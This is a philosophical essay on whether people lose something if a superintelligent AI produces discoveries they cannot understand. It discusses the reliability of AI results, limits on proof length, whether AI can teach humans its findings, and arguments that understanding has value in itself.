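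The history of scurvy is a harder case for defenders of understanding. James Lind's trial of remedies was what the James Lind Library calls "controlled empiricism", and did not rest on a theory of the disease. The Royal Navy later adopted the theory that acid cures scurvy. BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge* describes how the navy replaced Sicilian lemons with West Indian limes, expecting the limes to work better because they were supposedly more acidic. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy came back. Someone who knew about vitamin C could have predicted this, but a trial comparing lemons with limes would also have revealed the problem. The navy would have done better without its theory, which was false but which it took for understanding.

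### The cost of waiting

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical case, that a disease kills 500,000 people a year and an AI system can produce a treatment. People insist on understanding the work, which delays the treatment by two years. If everyone with the disease would otherwise have received it at once, the cost of the delay is the yearly number of deaths, multiplied by the share that the treatment prevents and by the length of the delay:

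```
500,000 × 100% × 2 years = 1,000,000 deaths
500,000 ×  60% × 2 years =   600,000 deaths
```

The delay could lead to at most a million deaths, or 600,000 if the treatment prevents only 60 per cent of deaths. It would be hard to tell the families that the time was spent making sure somebody understood the treatment.

Heidari and Mohseni's main reply is that doctors can use a treatment while researchers are still explaining it. Their rules determine which findings count as understood, and don't stop society from using the others. Clinical trials would still take time, but people who think reliable results are enough want those too, because trials show whether the treatment is reliable. If the two years were only for finding the explanation, the treatment wouldn't need to be delayed at all.

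This reply doesn't work if the delay comes earlier, while scientists insist on choosing the methods and interpreting the results themselves, because there is not yet a finished treatment to use. In such emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do all of the investigation and interpretation, although accountable people would still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. They would allow this only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose what they have done, and explaining the results gets priority afterwards. In the hypothetical case, if the treatment prevented 60 per cent of deaths, each month of democratic debate would lead to 25,000 avoidable deaths. It would therefore be wise to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency.

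Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining a treatment that already works still takes researchers away from looking for new ones. But an explanation can save lives too. Suppose that knowing why the treatment fails in some patients allowed researchers to prevent 70 per cent of deaths instead of 60. That would save another 50,000 people a year. At that rate, it would take 12 years to make up for the 600,000 deaths caused by delaying the treatment for two years, so on these figures it is better to use the treatment first and explain it afterwards. The figures are not a reason to skip the explanation, unless a superintelligence could find the improved treatment without anyone's help.

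### Instrumentalism

The results view is related to instrumentalism, the philosophical view that science aims at successful prediction and that theories are tools for achieving it. An instrumentalist can use the theory of electrons to predict what a meter will show without deciding whether electrons exist. Scientific realists think successful theories are probably at least roughly true. Their best-known argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

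In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) consider whether the success of machine learning, like that of scientific theories, is a sign that the systems contain approximate truths about what they predict. A realist about AI, who thinks they do, could still agree with the loss view, because people gain little understanding from a truth they can't extract from a network.

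*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions are scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. An instrumentalist would naturally reject the second claim. The paper keeps it and gives up the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge need not belong to individuals. So people can accept AlphaFold's predictions as knowledge without being instrumentalists.

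Instrumentalists can still value understanding as a tool. Kepler's laws predicted the orbits of the planets accurately, but *Starting at Go*, an article on protein-structure prediction, notes that their full power emerged only when Newton extracted the principles of mechanics from them. Newton's principles also apply to tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's laws do not cover. Understanding can also help people decide which predictions to ask for and notice when one is absurd. For instrumentalists, however, understanding is worth keeping only while it is useful, and a superintelligence might do all of this better than people. Checking the superintelligence itself would be the hardest task to hand over.

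### Reliability in new conditions

A good record can justify a lot of confidence. If a system answers *n* independent questions without a mistake, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 correct answers, that is about one error in 1,000. But this holds only if future questions come from the same source as the test questions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the conditions in training P and the conditions in use Q. The expected error in use is then:

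error under Q = error under P + (error under Q − error under P)

Ordinary testing measures the error under P but not the part in brackets. Suppose an AI system predicts which patients an antibiotic will cure. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, the mix of cases changes, but the system may still be right about each kind of patient. If the bacteria become resistant, patients with the same symptoms and test results no longer respond as they did before. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the most common mistake as naming a type of change without checking whether the part that should have stayed the same has. A doctor who knows how the antibiotic kills bacteria knows to look for resistance, while someone who has only the success rate will not find out until patients stop recovering.

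In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that a deep learning model's record of accuracy can't by itself justify believing that the model is reliable. Models that score equally well in tests can behave very differently in use, and in many fields extreme events are common enough that even a large test will miss some of them. Scientists usually can't inspect a model's rules to find out where it will fail.

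The obvious objection is that seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without knowing how lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus centuries before modern chemistry. Duede answers that a regular physical process connects such instruments to what they measure, so people can test their limits and then rely on them within those limits, whereas a deep learning model's output depends on a function it has learned. This slightly overstates how easily people can find an instrument's limits. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and someone who used a mercury thermometer only in mild weather would not discover that it fails there. Still, it is easier to list the conditions that might affect a thermometer than those that might affect a neural network. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but thinks philosophers need a new account of why.

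*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) compares neural networks with instruments and human witnesses, and finds that neither comparison quite fits. People understand how most instruments work, and a witness can be held accountable, but a neural network offers neither safeguard.

Testers can sometimes find failures without understanding them. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers identify almost any scene as a toaster. It is still not entirely clear why the attack works, but the researchers could see that the pictures did not show toasters. If a superintelligence made a mistake about something no human understood, people might not recognise the answer as wrong.

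People can establish reliability in new conditions without understanding, provided that they can run a test there, recognise a correct answer and survive the failures. Doctors can do this by repeating a drug trial in a new group of patients, unless the effects will take decades to appear. They would then have to rely on the superintelligence's own assurance, or on another AI system that might share its mistakes. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a check on AI should not depend entirely on the systems it is checking, and that people should first try to understand the findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse. Someone who cared only about results would have good reason to agree.

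## The view that AI can teach people what it discovers, and the limits of human minds

People may not have to work out an AI system's discoveries by themselves, because they could ask the system to explain them. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including teaching. It could explain a proof with unlimited patience and adapt its approach to each pupil. M. Levent Doğan asked in Proofs and Prompts why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems while remaining limited in other ways. But teaching also depends on the pupil, and some discoveries may be too difficult for any human to understand.

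### A village of mathematicians

Timothy Nguyen, whose reply to the Fields medallists appeared alongside Doğan's, agrees with them that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he thinks that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians began with geometric constructions and later accepted symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs, and Nguyen expects AI to be the next stage. He suggests that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to make sense of what an AI system produces. This could be useful, because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding. Experts already rely on theorems that they don't fully understand, and Nguyen sees no harm in their relying on formally verified machine proofs too.

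His example of a proof too long for any one person to absorb is the classification of the finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. But mathematicians wrote that proof, so at least one person understood each part when it was written. A village that received an equally long proof from a machine would start with no one who understood any of it. The villagers could, however, ask the machine questions, which isn't possible with an author who has died.

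Part of Nguyen's reply belongs to the results view. He calls understanding "a luxury" and points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, whereas anyone can now get their position from GPS without expertise. But people can rely on GPS without understanding it because its engineers do, so it is a better example of a village than of a world without understanding.

The history of science gives some support to the view that AI can teach people what it discovers. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, quote the philosopher Robert McCauley on three ideas that children now learn at school but that once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does today: that the earth moves, that microscopic organisms can kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

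In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compares the mass of machine-written proofs to the records of Tycho Brahe, who observed the planets for decades but could not find a simple description of how Mars moved. Johannes Kepler found one in Brahe's data. It reduced the error in Mars's predicted position from more than 4 degrees to less than a sixtieth of a degree, and Newton later explained why it worked. Aryal hopes mathematicians can learn from large collections of proofs in a similar way.

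Textbooks are a biased sample of ideas, though, because they contain only those that people managed to understand, and most of those ideas came from people. Kepler understood elliptical orbits before anyone tried to teach them, but nobody can guarantee that a human could understand a superintelligence's ideas.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, who imagined the oracle that predicts every experiment and explains nothing, argues that people could understand those ideas too. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time, so an old laptop can do whatever a supercomputer can, only much more slowly. Deutsch thinks a program can emulate everything a physical object does, including a brain. As *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* summarises the argument, the only limits are memory and processing speed, and people can always add more of both.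 If he is right, no mind could have ideas that people could never follow, because "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

The weak step in the argument is the inference that a person who can compute something can also explain it. With enough paper and a very long life, a clerk could do by hand all the arithmetic of a neural network that had discovered a drug, and might still have no idea why the drug works. Paper also doesn't increase how much a person can think about at once, which *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) puts at about seven items.

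Extra memory in the brain itself might help. But in a review of Deutsch's book on the subject, Fourmilab counts people's own descendants, who would far surpass them intellectually, among the tools that people might build. If explaining everything requires such descendants, Deutsch could be right and people as they are now could still understand very little of it.

*David Deutsch's worldview* summarizes another of Deutsch's arguments, that if nobody could explain something, there would have to be a reason why not, and that reason would itself be an explanation. But it would explain only why the thing can't be explained, just as knowing why nobody can read a burnt letter doesn't tell anyone what was in it.

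Even so, the argument from universality makes it less plausible that an AI might reason in a way no human could follow even one step at a time. A person can check any single step of a formal proof, but there may be too many steps, or nobody may be able to see the point of them.

### Questions that may be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some questions have ordinary answers that people can never reach. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey presumably cannot understand electrons, however patiently someone explains them, and a rat may be unable to understand things that a monkey can. McGinn saw no reason to think that people were an exception. Electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them, and there may likewise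 be true theories that no human can form.

McGinn's main example was how the brain produces consciousness. People can examine their own experience, but they learn nothing that way about how it depends on the brain. If they observe the brain instead, they find only things laid out in space. He argued that any new concepts scientists inferred from those observations would be of the same general kind and would not explain experience either. He thought more intelligence wouldn't help, because our descendants would "still be stumped", however large their brains, if they went on forming their concepts from perception and introspection.

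He left open whether a very different sort of mind could solve the problem or whether no possible mind could. If no mind can explain consciousness, a superintelligence can't either, and people would not be missing anything it knew. If a superintelligence could explain consciousness by forming concepts in some other way, it would know something it could never teach us, however well it taught.

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn showed only that people are baffled. Someone can have a true theory without finding it intuitive. Physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe subatomic particles accurately, even if none of them can picture a particle in two places at once. McGinn himself concedes that John Locke now seems to have been wrong to think that the true science of matter was forever beyond people.

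People can understand a true theory that nobody finds intuitive, so such theories don't by themselves support the loss view. Physicists, for example, can explain a quantum experiment, apply the theory to a new one and say what would happen if they changed the apparatus. They would pass any test of understanding that a teacher could set, and they lack only a sense that the theory is natural. An AI teacher could therefore succeed without making its discoveries seem obvious. Neither McGinn nor his critics can say in advance which discoveries people could learn even to that degree.

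### Theorems whose proofs are too long

In mathematics, it is possible to prove that some results are out of reach, because their proofs are too long. Take Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose there were a computable function *f*, meaning one that a program can calculate, such that every provable statement of length *n* had a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. A program could then decide whether any given statement was provable:

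1. Measure the statement's length, *n*, and calculate the limit *N* = *f*(*n*).
2. List every string of up to *N* symbols. If the language has *k* different symbols, there are *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᴺ such strings, which is an enormous number but a finite one.
3. Check whether any of them is a proof of the statement.
4. If one of them is, the statement is provable. If none is, the statement has no proof of any length, because a provable statement would have had one within the limit.

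No such program can exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program stops, Peano arithmetic has a proof of this, which sets out each step of the run. If it never stops, there is no proof that it stops, assuming that Peano arithmetic has no proofs of false statements of this kind. So a program that could decide which statements are provable could also decide which programs stop. Since this is impossible, the function *f* does not exist.

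For any computable limit on proof length, such as 2 to the power *n* or a tower of 2s *n* levels high, where *n* is the length of the theorem's statement, there is a theorem whose shortest proof exceeds the limit. *The nature of properly human mathematics* connects very long proofs with Turing's result and argues that progress per mathematician should slow. The slowdown is less certain, because mathematicians can choose questions with shorter answers.

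*Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) explains why the shortest proof of a provable statement can't exceed a limit that depends on the statement's length. Only finitely many statements have a given length, and each provable one has a shortest proof, so the longest of those proofs sets the limit. But no program can calculate that limit for every length.

Very long proofs are an obstacle for AI systems too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) imagine AI agents a billion times faster than people and conclude that even these agents could not cope with proofs a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lines long. The theorem therefore doesn't show that AI can understand anything that people can't. Whether such a gap exists depends on how long the proofs of interesting theorems are and how much they can be shortened.

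### How axioms and concepts shorten proofs

The length of a proof depends partly on what its author may assume. In 1936, Kurt Gödel published his speed-up theorem, which shows that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. One example is a statement about its own proofs:

*This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols.*

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true. A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and someone could show this within Peano arithmetic by writing out the proof and checking it. Peano arithmetic would then contradict itself. The statement does have a longer proof in Peano arithmetic, which checks that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols proves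 it, but that takes more than a googolplex symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the reasoning in this paragraph becomes a proof short enough for anyone to read.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found a more general version. If a strong enough theory gains any axiom *A* that it could not already prove, no computable function limits how much longer the old proofs can be than the new ones. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this result.

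To see why, consider statements of the form "*A* or *B*". With *A* as an axiom, each takes about a line to prove. If a computable function limited how much longer the proofs were without *A*, a program could search all proofs up to that limit and decide, for every *B*, whether the old theory proves "*A* or *B*". That would also decide whether *B* follows from the old theory together with the denial of *A*, and no program can do that for every *B* in a theory this strong.

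An AI could make some unreadably long proofs short by adopting new axioms, but readers would need a reason to accept those axioms. If their only reason were that the AI recommended them, they would still be relying on its testimony.

Mathematicians more often shorten their arguments with new concepts, which need no new assumptions. Writing a million as a row of strokes takes a million strokes, but place notation takes seven digits. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues argue in *Compression is all you need* (2026) that all human mathematics works like this. They examined Mathlib, a library of more than 460,000 definitions and theorems in Lean. Its entries build on earlier entries, in chains up to about 300 layers deep. If every term were replaced with its definition, the length of a typical entry would roughly double with each layer, and the largest entry would grow to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. As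 written, entries hardly get longer with depth, and Barkeshli and colleagues put the largest at about 600 lines.

That entry would be beyond any mind, human or artificial, if judged by its fully expanded length. So people may be able to learn a machine's proof that looks hopelessly long, once somebody finds the right concepts.

This may not work for some truths. Aksenov and colleagues also studied simple mathematical systems in which the order of symbols matters, and found that even a fairly large set of abbreviations shortens the hardest cases by at most a constant factor. Barkeshli and colleagues give the example of a long logical formula with no particular structure, which either has a solution or doesn't. A computer might settle this by brute force, with no idea behind the answer. There would then be no explanation to teach, and people who were told the answer would not be missing an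 insight.

Current AI systems don't shorten their proofs as much as they could. Aryal analysed 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs, and measured how much shorter the proofs would be if each repeated piece appeared only once. The AI proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving, compared with 73 per cent in Mathlib. For proofs that don't call on automated tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. Intermediate claims lengthened 40 per cent of the AI proofs, compared with 13 per cent of those in Mathlib. These figures measure tidiness more than insight, and a person or a program could tidy the proofs later. But the figures suggest that a system can find a proof without organising it the way a reader would want.

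### What someone could learn in a working life

Even good concepts take time to learn. A mathematician who read 10 pages carefully every working day, for 250 days a year and 40 years, would get through 100,000 pages:

```
10 pages × 250 days × 40 years = 100,000 pages
```

A mathematician who reads 2,500 pages a year could read 100,000 pages in a 40-year career, and a reader a billion times faster could read 100 trillion. Both could read a proof of 1,000 pages and neither could read one of a googol pages, but only the faster reader could finish a proof of between 100,000 and 100 trillion pages. A proof of 10 million pages would take the mathematician 4,000 years, so people could understand it in principle if they lived that long, but not within a career. A thousand mathematicians could read it in four years by dividing it up, but each would know only a thousandth of the proof, and someone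 would still have to see how the parts fit together.

Ted Chiang (2000) described people in this position in "Catching crumbs from the table", a short story in *Nature* written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans now do the scientific research. They owe their abilities to a gene therapy performed before their brains developed, and they share their findings through "digital neural transfer". Journals print translations into human language, but these puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Some human scientists have left the field. Others interpret the metahumans' work by deciphering their publications, taking apart their devices and remotely monitoring a particle collider under the Gobi Desert.

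Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were already available. The editorial replies that people are not competing with metahumans and might notice applications that metahumans overlook, such as a way for ordinary people to upgrade their minds gradually.

Chiang's story is not evidence, but it describes specific obstacles to understanding. His scientists understand some metahuman work, including publications on tissue compatibility that are ten years old by the time anyone deciphers them. They struggle with newer work partly because they never fully understood the earlier work. The metahumans also have little interest in human concerns, but this need not be true of AI, since people could build systems whose main purpose is to teach.

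Chess players already learn from machines that play far better than they do. Carter notes that top grandmasters, who study with chess programs, are stronger than any previous generation, although the programs often choose moves that nobody fully understands. For a time, people and computers played best together. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated both grandmasters and supercomputers. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in less than four hours. After that, a human partner no longer improved a machine's play, but people have kept learning from the machines.

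Carter warns that science is harder than chess, because an AI scientist could change the basic concepts of a field, while the rules of chess stay fixed. Scientists have taken generations to absorb such changes, and AI could make them in years or months.

The number of discoveries may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any one of them. Suppose that 50,000 mathematicians studied AI results full time, and that each result took five of them a month. They could absorb 120,000 results a year. If AI produced a million a year, they would have to ignore 88 per cent, even if they were capable of learning any one of them.

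Carter fears that discoveries would be "effectively stranded," buried in more output than any human institution could handle. He wants people to build AI systems designed to explain findings rather than make them, as a "translation layer" between human and AI science, but he would not slow the research down. Barkeshli and colleagues expect human mathematics to flourish and become more popular than ever, because AI would help people understand faster and give them new directions to explore. But they also expect the capacity of the human mind to remain the bottleneck, and they worry that people who leave the details to AI may understand less, as drivers who follow GPS can lose their sense of direction.

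Better explanations would let people learn more results, but someone would still have to choose which ones. Nguyen hopes that mathematicians will decide what is worth understanding. They can't study a million results to find the best 120,000, so they might have to ask the AI which ones to study.

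## Whether understanding is valuable in itself

A society with a reliable superintelligence would need a reason to spend years studying its results. Most reasons so far have been practical. People who understand a result can apply it to new cases and may notice when it fails, but a good enough superintelligence could do both for them. The loss view would then depend heavily on the claim that understanding has intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake. Heidari and Mohseni make this claim in a single sentence, citing the philosophers Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard in support.

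### The road to Larissa

Kvanvig and Pritchard were responding to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks why knowledge is better than a belief that merely happens to be true. A traveller who guesses the right road to Larissa will arrive just as surely as one who knows the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains Plato's answer that knowledge is tied down, like the mythical statues of Daedalus. A traveller who knows the way is less likely to lose confidence and turn back if the road seems at first to go in the wrong direction. But this is a practical advantage, so it doesn't show that knowledge is valuable for its own sake.

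The philosopher Linda Zagzebski made the puzzle harder by comparing beliefs to coffee. A reliable coffee machine is worth more than an unreliable one because it makes more good cups, but a good cup tastes no better for having come from the reliable machine. Now suppose that knowledge is a true belief reached by a reliable method. The method is valuable because it tends to produce true beliefs, but once someone has the true belief, the method's reliability seems to add nothing. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth swamps the value of the method.

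If the swamping argument is right, it supports the results view. A superintelligence that is nearly always right is like an excellent coffee machine, and people who accept its answers get true beliefs, which according to the argument are the only thing of value.

The argument relies on the principle that if something is valuable only as a means to a further good, it adds nothing once that good is present. J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis point out that anyone who accepts this should also accept that such a thing adds nothing when the good is absent. Good evidence would then never make a belief better, whether the belief was true or false, and few people want to say that. Other critics deny that a thing's history matters only as a means. Many people would value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact replica. Perhaps people can similarly be reasonable in valuing a belief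 more because of how they came to hold it.

### Kvanvig's proposal

In *Knowledge and Understanding*, Kvanvig (2003) concluded that knowledge is valuable but no more valuable than some of its parts. Most philosophers would say that a true belief held on good grounds isn't knowledge if it is right only by luck, as when someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. A definition of knowledge therefore needs a further condition to exclude such cases, and Kvanvig could find nothing valuable in that condition. He also noted that some scholars translate Plato's Greek word for "knowledge" as "understanding", so the *Meno* may not have been about knowledge in the modern sense.

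Understanding, on his account, requires a grasp of how the pieces of a body of information fit together. A student could believe every sentence in a textbook without seeing how any of them bears on another. Seeing the connections gives the student something that the true sentences did not, so the value of their truth can't swamp the value of understanding. A critic could reply that the connections are just further truths, but even then the student was missing the most important ones.

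Kvanvig later traced the value of understanding to curiosity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, he argues that whatever curiosity ordinarily drives people to pursue has value because of its place in how their minds work, and that curiosity typically drives them to pursue understanding.

Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, asks whether this gets the explanation backwards, since people may want to make sense of the world because doing so is good. He also points out that a false theory can satisfy people's curiosity. A believer in astrology, for example, may feel that everything makes sense. Kvanvig admits that apparent understanding can satisfy someone who has been deceived.

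The curiosity account also fits poorly with the loss view. Evans and Duede feared that control without understanding would weaken people's curiosity. If understanding is valuable only because people are curious, then a society that stopped being curious would lose nothing of value by not understanding. Kvanvig could reply that he means the curiosity people normally have, but he would then need to explain why the normal amount is the right one.

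### Understanding as an achievement

Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, gives a different reason. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An achievement is a success that comes from someone's own ability, and that involves either overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of skill.
2. Achievements are valuable for their own sake.
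3. Understanding why something is so always involves an achievement.
4. Therefore, understanding is valuable for its own sake.

Knowledge, in contrast, can come without any achievement. A visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower may come to know where it is, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit.

Pritchard included obstacles and skill in his definition because picking up a mug of tea is a success through ability but hardly an achievement. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, doubts that skill is enough. If Tiger Woods sinks his hundredth long putt in a row with a casual swing, he shows great skill, but that putt may no longer feel like an achievement to him or anyone else.

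To support the second premise, Pritchard asks people to imagine choosing between merely succeeding at something and succeeding in a way that counts as an achievement, with "no practical costs or benefits" either way. He expects them to prefer the achievement, and most people probably would. For example, we think differently of a surgeon who picks the right blood vessel for a heart bypass by skill and one who picks it by luck, even if both patients do equally well.

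Skilfully counting the blades of grass on a lawn also seems to be an achievement, and so does a well-organised genocide. Pritchard's defenders reply that every achievement has some value as an achievement, even if its other features make it worthless or terrible overall. This reply saves the premise but makes it much weaker. If counting grass has some value for its own sake, it can't have much, and understanding might have no more.

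The third premise is the least convincing. Whiting imagines noticing slugs on his dying lettuces and immediately understanding why the lettuces are dying. He overcomes no obstacle and uses hardly any skill. Pritchard accepts that understanding can come easily but insists that it still requires significant ability. But if spotting slugs takes enough ability, picking up the mug should too. In another example, Whiting's son discovers the slugs and tells him. Whiting now understands what is happening to his lettuces, but the credit belongs to his son.

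Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, suggest a repair. They distinguish understanding a single fact from understanding a whole subject, and argue that only the second always involves an achievement of Pritchard's kind. Understanding ecology, for example, takes more than a single easy observation. The repair does little to weaken the loss view, because its holders worry mainly about people ceasing to understand whole subjects, such as biology and number theory.

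### Whether understanding is only more knowledge

Kvanvig and Pritchard both distinguish understanding from knowledge. Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, thinks instead that a person understands why something happened if and only if they know why it happened. A tradition going back to Aristotle similarly holds that understanding is knowledge of causes. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, explains that on this traditional view, people come to understand an eclipse by learning more about it, without needing a special "superknowledge".

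In Pritchard's main counterexample, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The son now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Sliwa replies that the father simply knows more. He knows that frayed cables can give off sparks, that people sometimes burn down houses for the insurance money, and that others fall asleep holding cigarettes. When he hears that the wiring was to blame, he can rule out insurance fraud and a cigarette, while his son may learn only that nobody started the fire on purpose. If the son doesn't know at all what faulty wiring is, Sliwa doubts that he even knows why the house burned down, and thinks he knows only that the adults' sentence is true.

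Kvanvig and Pritchard also argue that understanding can survive some kinds of luck that destroy knowledge. Sliwa considers a surgeon who happens to read about a new hepatitis drug in the only accurate journal in a stack. On Kvanvig and Pritchard's view, the surgeon could understand why the drug works without knowing why it works, which sounds like a contradiction. Sliwa compares the surgeon to a detective who notices a crucial clue only because a spider walks over it. Despite that luck, the detective surely knows who committed the murder. The comparison seems right, and it removes one of the main reasons for separating understanding from knowledge.

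Sliwa's account has more trouble explaining the ability to use what one knows. An expert guitarist can tell a beginner exactly how to play a difficult riff, and the beginner may believe every word and still be unable to play it. Students can likewise recite Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then fail to solve a problem with it. Sliwa could say that they lack further facts about how the law applies. But a student who understands the law can solve problems that no teacher has thought of, and it is hard to explain this ability as just knowing more facts. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, goes further, arguing that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

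Even if Sliwa is right, understanding could still have intrinsic value, because some knowledge could be worth having for its own sake. Her view fits well with what Pritchard's *Understanding and veritism* calls veritism, the idea that truth is the fundamental good in matters of belief and that knowledge and understanding get their value from it. A veritist can say that people who understand the fire are better off because they have more of the truth about it.

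The loss would then be a matter of degree. Sliwa thinks people can gain understanding from testimony, as they do from lectures and textbooks, but how much they gain depends on what they already know. A superintelligence that told people the causes of things would give them some understanding. But people who had stopped learning science would be in the position of the boy whose father told him about the wiring.

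### Trivial truths

Some understanding seems to be worth nothing, such as Grimm's example of understanding why a feather fell in one direction and not another. It would be odd to say that this is more valuable than any piece of knowledge, however important. Grimm suggests comparing understanding only with knowledge of the same thing. The claim would then be that understanding why the feather fell as it did is better than having merely heard the cause from someone else.

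Grimm defends this more modest claim with the idea that a mind can mirror the world more or less deeply. A student who accepts Newton's law on a teacher's word has a true belief about force, mass and acceleration, but one who grasps how a change in one of them alters the others also has something of the law's structure in mind. Grimm also uses Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise agrees that if certain premises are true, the conclusion must be true, but he never sees that the conclusion follows. He could keep accepting more truths without grasping how any of them are connected.

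This describes well what the student and the Tortoise are missing, but it doesn't prove that having it is good in itself. Grimm admits that this value is more open to doubt than the practical one. If nobody cares about the feather, it is not obvious that mirroring its fall more deeply makes anything better.

A defender of intrinsic value could accept this and say that the value of understanding, like that of remembering, depends on the subject. Understanding how life began might then be valuable in itself, even though understanding the feather was not. The defender would still have to say what makes a subject important. If it is important because it leads to cures, the value of understanding it is instrumental. A better answer is that some truths explain many others, as evolution explains both the shape of a finch's beak and the resistance of bacteria to antibiotics.

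If so, the number of results that nobody understands is a poor measure of the loss. People who had time to learn only a small fraction of a superintelligence's results might still keep much of what makes understanding valuable, as long as that fraction included the ideas that explain most of the rest.

### Pleasure and use

A harder objection for Kvanvig and Pritchard is that people value understanding only because it is useful or enjoyable. Understanding how parts of the world depend on each other helps people predict and control them, which explains much of the interest in it. Pleasure may explain some of the rest. 3:16 AM's *understanding understanding*, an interview with Grimm, describes a 2012 exchange in which the comedian Stephen Colbert asked what people get from knowing about the Higgs boson, and the physicist Sean Carroll replied, "We get the happy feeling that we understand how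 the universe works."

Grimm thinks people want to actually make sense of the world, not just feel that they have. If only the happy feeling mattered, a false theory would do just as well as a true one. Someone in the Middle Ages who explained melancholy by an excess of black bile may have felt the same satisfaction as a modern neuroscientist. But most people who found out that their favourite theory was false would think they had been missing something, even if they had enjoyed believing it.

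Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters can explain this too. False theories tend to cause trouble later, and finding out that they are false is unpleasant. As long as understanding normally brings both pleasure and practical benefits, ordinary examples can't show whether it is also valuable in itself. The obvious way to find out is to compare cases that differ in understanding but not in pleasure or practical benefits.

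### Two worlds

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two states of the universe with equal virtue and pleasure. In one of them, people have a far greater understanding of nature and its laws. Ross thought nobody could doubt that that state was better.

The comparison is easy to adapt to a world with superintelligence. Suppose that a superintelligence looks after two worlds and never fails, and that both have the same medicines, wealth and amount of pleasure. In one world, people know why the medicines work, why the night sky is dark and why children resemble their parents. In the other, people know these facts but have no idea why they are true. They aren't unhappy about this, and music and friendship give them whatever pleasure they miss from science.

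Health, wealth and pleasure are equal in both worlds, so anyone who prefers the world with understanding must have some other reason. They might be bothered by the other world's dependence on a machine, which makes its people seem too much like pets, rather than by its lack of understanding. But Ross's original comparison contains no machine, and many people who consider it still prefer the world with greater understanding. This gives some support to the claim that understanding has intrinsic value.

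Ross's comparison of the two worlds is weak support, because people may not be able to imagine it as described. Understanding has been useful throughout human history, so they may naturally keep suspecting that the people without it will eventually get into trouble, even after being assured that they won't. The people who consider such questions are also an unusual group. Most philosophers have chosen to spend their lives trying to understand things, so it would be surprising if they thought understanding had no value in itself. If someone who prefers farming to physics thinks neither world is better, Ross has no further argument to offer.

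The comparison also doesn't show how much understanding is worth. To find out, we would have to improve the world without understanding and see when people change their minds. Many people might still choose understanding if everyone in the world without it lived a day longer, but far fewer would if the gain were ten years, and changing their minds would seem reasonable. So someone who agrees with Ross can consistently think that a cure nobody understands is far better than no cure.

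### If only the AI understands

If no person in the second world understands anything about nature but the superintelligence understands all of it, the value of understanding might have been lost, or it might only have moved from people to the machine.

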